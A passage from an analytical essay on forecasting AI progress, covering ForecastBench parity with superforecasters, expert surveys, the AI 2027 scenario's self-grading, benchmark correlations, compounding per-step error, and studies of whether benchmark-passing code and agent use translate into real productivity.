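| ForecastBench's original paper | Training compute | When a model uses about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations |
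| June 2025 | Three record-setters, all questions | December 2028 |
| June 2025 | Three record-setters, resolved questions only | May 2034 |
| October 2025 | Best models by release date | November 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028) |
| Later update | The same, with newer models | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) |

The two lines from June 2025 come from *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, which warned that three points were far too few. The post also notes that Grok 3, released in February 2025, had already used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. At the growth rate it cites, the largest training run would have reached the paper's threshold that spring, more than a year before any system matched the superforecasters. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

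In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the best of them from the company Cassi AI. AI systems had already matched superforecasters in May on the questions about data series. Bastani and colleagues had predicted June 2026 for those questions by fitting a separate line to them. Their overall line put parity in November, a few months late, but July is well within its interval.

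But the trend line and the outcome involve different kinds of system. In October 2025, the models on the leaderboard used basic prompts and couldn't read the news. Cassi's system searches for recent information, combines several models and uses another model to review their reasoning. Part of this gain came from the software around the model, as with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Models without that software might have taken longer to reach the same result.

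The comparison with people is also weaker than it sounds. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same limitation and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Results are also more likely to be statistically indistinguishable when few questions have been resolved.

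On market questions, the models also see a recent market price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had mostly copied it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August 2026 and found that none reliably beat the price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, so parity on this half of the test may mean only that both are about as good as the market.

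Metaculus runs a contest between bots and professional forecasters, in which a score of 0 means equal accuracy and a negative score means the bots did worse. The best bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −8.6 in the fourth. At that rate they would have matched the professionals around the third quarter of 2025, but their next score was −17.7. The professionals were still ahead in early 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026).

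### Expert panels that expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After GPT-5.2's result came out, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

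The forecast's slope was too low from the start. Going from 14% to 33% in four years is a gain of 0.02 a month in log-odds. Performance on METR's software tasks had been improving at about 0.2 a month, ten times as fast. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but a forecaster needs a reason to expect progress to be that much slower.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, METR's record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

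These medians are close to what METR's original long-run trend implies. Starting from 1.5 hours, a doubling time of 207 days gives 3.5 hours by the end of December. The faster trend since 2024, with a doubling time of 89 days, gives 11 hours. The panel may not have calculated its forecasts this way, but anyone who fitted the trend only to recent models would have been less surprised in May.

### The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario

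Most forecasts in this record were too low, but *AI 2027*, a scenario meant to describe unusually fast progress, mostly overshot. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. It describes how AI might take over programming and then AI research by the end of 2027, with figures for the steps along the way. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

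That figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group preferred to average within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

The largest clear miss was again on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than forecast, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

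Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace predicted by a central trajectory from the group's own model, but only 66% of the pace shown by the curve on the graph it published, which contained an error.

The scenario's prediction of how much AI speeds up AI research was hard to grade because nobody knows the current speed-up. The group later lowered its estimate of what the speed-up had been at the start. Even for coding alone, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites estimates ranging from 1.04 times, in a METR study that may be biased downwards, to 4 times, in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

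Scaling the whole scenario down to 65% would also have been a poor forecast for the following months. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that progress in coding agents had been faster than the group expected.

### Questions about the end of 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026. It closed on 25 January (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 2026), and the outcomes depend on end-of-December figures.

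One of its questions is about the doubling time of METR's horizons. Traders on a matching Manifold market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, put a 70% chance on a doubling time of less than four and a half months. If METR changes its tasks, the new set counts only if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. The tasks METR added in November were longer and more open-ended, so the answer may depend on a ruling about whether the new set qualifies.

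Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is a forecasting question about Humanity's Last Exam, on which the record score was 38.3% in February. Forecasters put the chance of a final score below 50% at zero. Because experts disputed about 15% of the public answers, forecasts of very high scores should allow for a ceiling below 100%, as forecasts for SWE-bench Verified should have.

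### How much so small a record can establish

The record contains fewer independent tests than it seems to. The survey and *AI 2027* both use SWE-bench Verified, and Eli Lifland worked on both. The announcement of o3 changed the starting point for two of the survey's five benchmarks. A strong or weak year for the leading developers shifts every forecast in the same direction.

Five results also provide little evidence about whether a forecaster's intervals are well calibrated. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the result 80% of the time has a 74% chance of getting at least four out of five right. If the intervals contain it only 60% of the time, the chance is still 34%.

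Longer forecasts are even scarcer. In 2021, Hypermind forecasters expected accuracy on MATH to reach 52% in June 2025, but it had almost reached that level three years earlier. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) looked at 111 questions from 2019, some with horizons of more than six years. Only 69 had a clear answer by June 2023.

The choice of questions is probably the most serious limitation. Organisers ask about tests that people are watching and on which they expect scores to rise, and the AI Digest survey concentrated on skills useful for AI research, which developers work hardest to improve. Steinhardt's contest was an exception because it included a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate manipulation. The 2022 result on that test was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%. There are too few forecasts about tests like this to estimate how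 often extrapolation fails because progress stalls. Drawing benchmarks at random from all those published in a given year, and asking for a forecast on each, would give a fairer record.

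## What does a lower error rate say about capability outside the test?

Even a correct forecast of a benchmark score is of little use if the score is unrelated to anything else. People infer from a falling error rate that models are getting better at other tests and more useful at work. The evidence for the first inference is much stronger.

### From one test to other tests

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and compared the rankings pair by pair. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. It was 0.79 for tests from the same field and 0.68 for tests from different fields, so a mathematics test predicts the ranking on a programming test almost as well as another mathematics test does. (Epoch AI's description of its method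 gives these two figures the other way round.)

Much of this agreement comes from the spread in the models' release dates. Suppose scores on two tests both rise by one unit a year, and each model also deviates from the trend by about half a unit, independently on each test. The two tests then correlate at 0.92 across models released over six years, but at only 0.25 across models released within one year. Epoch AI gives METR's time horizons as an example, because they cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. If two models were released close together, the one that scores higher on one test may therefore score lower on another, even when the tests correlate highly over many years.

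*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* ran a stricter check. It fitted a line from benchmark results to the logarithm of the METR time horizon, using about 60% of the models that have one, and then predicted the horizons of the rest. R² is the share of the variance in those horizons that the predictions explain.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Combined capability index | 0.85 |
| FrontierMath | 0.97 |
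| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified | below 0 |

The other 20 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's data. Six single benchmarks, including FrontierMath, beat the index, but each had at most 13 models, about half as many as the index had. With so few models, a very high R² can easily be luck.

An R² below zero means that the predictions were worse than predicting the average horizon for every model. This is surprising for SWE-bench Verified, because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks too. The small sample may explain it. If ten models overlap, only about four are left for checking, and one badly predicted model can push R² below zero. Developers have also tuned their models to this test more than to most. This result is a good reason not to forecast from SWE-bench Verified alone, but it doesn't show that the test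 is unrelated to programming ability.

The fitted line for the index is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where C is capability. It gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, where METR's figure is 3.5, and 108 minutes for o3, where METR's is 110. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it gives 37 minutes, against about an hour. The ten most capable models in the data lay within about 0.2 units of one another, which corresponds to a factor of 2.1 in the horizon. An error the size of the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be enough to reorder most of them. The index can therefore predict roughly how long a task a model can handle, but not which of several leading models can handle the longest one.

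### Specialisation and what a single number hides

If one general ability explained all the scores, any variation the index failed to predict would be noise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for a pattern in that variation. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the one that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

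The first component explained about half of the variance and had similar positive weights on every major benchmark, so it looks like general capability. The second had positive weights on tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights on tests of video and image understanding and on FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Someone who picked a model for office work by its overall score would have underrated Claude.

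This second component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with components found in random data. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models. This probably makes the scores look more one-dimensional than they are. The newest model in either list is GPT-5, so the pattern may have changed since.

A forecaster needs to know why the first component is so large. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" case, a single underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, and a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In the "contingent" case, abilities are separate, but developers work on many of them at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but a lower error rate on today's tests would predict progress on unusual work only in the deep case. In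 the contingent case, it would predict progress only in the areas developers had worked on.

The second component is weak evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. An uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual would be a better test, and ARC-AGI-3 came close to being one. Models' low scores on it in the spring of 2026 also point to the contingent case, but the rapid rise in scores afterwards fits either case.

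A single number also hides how people and models differ. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places groups of people on the same scale as the models, but notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. No single order of difficulty is right for both, so it fits four separate skills. A model with the same overall score as a human expert may still fail at things the expert finds easy, and a job usually includes some of those.

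### When a small fall in error matters

Many jobs consist of steps that all have to go right. If a model fails each step with probability e, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the job, its chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e)^n

This equals one half at about n = 0.69/e, so halving e doubles the length of job that the model completes half the time.

| Error per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
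|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17 | 5 |
| 2% | 34 | 11 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 |

If each step succeeds or fails independently and one failed step fails the whole job, a half-point gain in single-step accuracy, from 99% to 99.5%, raises a model's chance of finishing a 69-step job from 50% to 71%.

The model predicts 80% success at about 0.22/e steps, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, whatever the value of e. In METR's data, Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio of only 0.17 to 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5 was further from the prediction. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 93 minutes, but METR measured 27.

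Claude Opus 4.5 therefore failed short tasks far more often than its success on long ones would suggest. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose the model can't do 16% of tasks at every length, and makes independent mistakes at a constant rate on the rest. Its 50% horizon of 289 minutes then implies an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which matches the measured value. The 16% was chosen to produce this match, so the match doesn't prove the explanation. But Kwa and colleagues also found that different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73, which supports the view that some tasks are hard for reasons other than length.

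The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If independent mistakes caused every failure, a model could reach any level of reliability by making fewer of them. But if it lacks the skills for 16% of the tasks, its success rate can't pass 84% until it gains them, even if it makes no mistakes on the rest.

The step model also treats every mistake as final, but a model can notice and fix one. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that 12 of 31 failures by GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by o1. A long task may give a model more chances to test and repair its work, which would raise success on long tasks above the step model's prediction. METR estimates both horizons from a fitted curve and had few long tasks, so part of the mismatch may come from the measurement.

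The rule that halving the error rate doubles the feasible task length is therefore too simple. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5, the error rate on short tasks falls by only about a third when the 50% horizon doubles, so reliability on short tasks improves more slowly than growth in the horizon suggests.

### Code that passes the tests

Automatic tests check whether code works, but a project's maintainers also care whether they can read it and keep it working for years. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. In 38% of attempts, its code passed all the hidden tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code.

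Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix them, about a third of the time the original work had taken. The estimate is rough and covers only four cases, but it suggests that the code, though unfinished, might have saved time for someone who wanted a first draft.

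In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each submission. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%.

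After this correction, the acceptance rate was on average 24 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any solution that failed the tests. In a small check that supported this assumption, maintainers accepted a failing solution for only one of 27 tasks.

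It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the test score. A slower rise in points also doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers have become less likely to accept a passing solution. If they always accepted half of the passing solutions, and the test score rose from 40% to 70%, acceptance would rise from 20% to 35%, which is half as many points.

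The reasons for rejection also changed from one model to the next. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly moved, but the error rate on the tests fell, and many solutions that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests couldn't measure.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a rejected solution. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24 points shouldn't be applied to current models.

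These results help explain why, in an earlier METR trial from 2025, experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly when they used AI tools, even though the best models of the time solved 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If half of the working solutions still need repair, developers spend much of the time they save on writing code checking which ones do.

### More code, fewer finished products

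In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI from lines of code to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

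The tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. Adopting autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. The increase was 140% with the second generation and 180% with all three. The effect was smaller at each later stage of production.

| Output | Multiple after adopting all three generations |
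|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links. People still have to review changes and decide when a product is ready, and more code doesn't replace that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so the two mostly complement each other. If code and review counted equally in a simple production model with that elasticity, 2.8 times as much code would raise output by 24%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows why a further fall in the error rate can barely raise output when it only makes code more plentiful. A fall that let people skip some of the review would raise output much more.

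They also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new products had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new products in their first three months hadn't risen in any, and more new products failed to find even a modest audience. The extra products may be poor, or customers may need time to discover them, and the data can't show which.

The study doesn't directly measure software quality, and it leaves out programs that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more. It counts releases but not their size, so it would also miss an improvement if each release now contains more. It measures the effect of adopting tools rather than the effect of a given fall in error, though the effects did follow the timing of major model launches.

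### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' use of coding agents come closer to a series of error rates on real work. An automatic classifier judges whether the agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and leaves out uncertain outcomes. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose from January to July 2026. But over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so success on tasks of that length is often the joint work of a researcher and an agent.

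Usage rose as well. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day. OpenAI cautions that such figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and it doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much as they suggest.

The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam has used OpenAI's data to argue that progress on real work is much slower than on tests. His *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His later *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used newer data to compare OpenAI's tasks with forecasts based on METR's horizons. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied,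 and the gap was widening.

OpenAI's success rates for March and October, on tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight, allow a rough check. METR's kind of curve, drawn through the middle of each group, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

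The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not far behind METR's recent trend, while the horizon at 80% hardly grew. Naam's reading is therefore plausible for reliable work, but progress was fast for work where a 50% failure rate is acceptable. The 80% figures are fragile because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups. If October's success rate on the longest tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the last 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes.

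Two things could make OpenAI's agents look worse than they are. Researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, so the average task within each group may have become harder. Also, if the time estimates assume someone who already knows OpenAI's code, the horizons aren't comparable with METR's. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and Kwa and colleagues found that AI performance was in line with the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'. A task that takes an insider sixteen minutes could take a contractor one and a half to five hours. That could explain much of the gap between OpenAI's horizons and METR's, but not the slow growth of the 80% horizon.

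### Do tests overstate usefulness, or predict it with a lag?

According to one view, tests overstate usefulness because a benchmark needs tasks that a program can score, which favours tidy tasks with a clear goal. Naam calls this a selection bias in benchmarks. METR adds that developers train models with the same kind of automatic scoring, so models should improve most on the work that tests can measure. Epoch AI describes even the tasks in RE-Bench, which METR built to measure AI research, as very "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

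In a keynote published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University said that deployment depends on more than capability, although the public tends to take rising benchmark scores to mean that agents will soon take over jobs. Consistent with this, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) notes that many tools now have near-perfect scores on established programming tests, while the evidence on productivity remains mixed.

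The opposing view is that real usefulness follows test scores after a delay. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, points out that coding agents spread rapidly as time horizons grew, and that people use them for these longer tasks. He adds that much of an AI researcher's day goes to jobs that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, which are now within the models' range. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such agents, but their spread is not in dispute.

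Revenue is the strongest evidence for this side. The leading developers' combined revenue at the end of 2025 was almost twice the AI Digest survey's median forecast, even though its respondents expected fast progress. Epoch AI suggests that revenue may be a counterexample to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict but more useful at the rate sceptics predict. Customers rarely keep paying for something useless. But revenue also grows when more people buy a product that hasn't improved, and companies may pay for tools before they know whether they save money. Revenue shows that buyers expect value, whereas Demirer and colleagues measured how much finished software was produced.

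METR's report on Anthropic is sometimes cited for the same view. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, which would be a large practical effect. However, the report measures progress by Anthropic's internal capability index, and much of its evidence is secret, so outsiders can't check how far the gain extends beyond the tests.

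If usefulness lags test scores by a fixed time, performance on real work today should match test scores from some months ago. If tests overstate usefulness more and more, that delay should grow. The current delay is hard to estimate because the estimate depends on how fast scores are rising. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 3.5 points a month up to May 2025, and at that pace the 24-point gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions amounts to a delay of about seven months. In the half-year before February 2026, the record rose by only about one point a month, which would make the same gap a delay of about two years. METR's maintainer study can't show whether the delay is growing, because it is too small and the newest model it tested is too old. Repeating it every few months with the same maintainers would be one of the most informative ways to improve these forecasts.

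Others are trying to measure messy work directly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experiments in which models run simulated vending machines, organise live events, or manage a real café and shop with staff, suppliers and paperwork. It lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting general AI. These experiments are realistic, but each is a single case, so nobody can yet calculate an error rate from them or track one from release to release.

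For now, what a lower error rate implies about capability outside the test depends partly on what happens when a model fails. A programmer who can check a result in a minute gains from an agent that succeeds half the time, and on that measure performance improved almost as fast on OpenAI's tasks as on METR's tests. A company that wants to stop checking results needs a success rate far above 80%, and the evidence of rapid progress at that level is much weaker.
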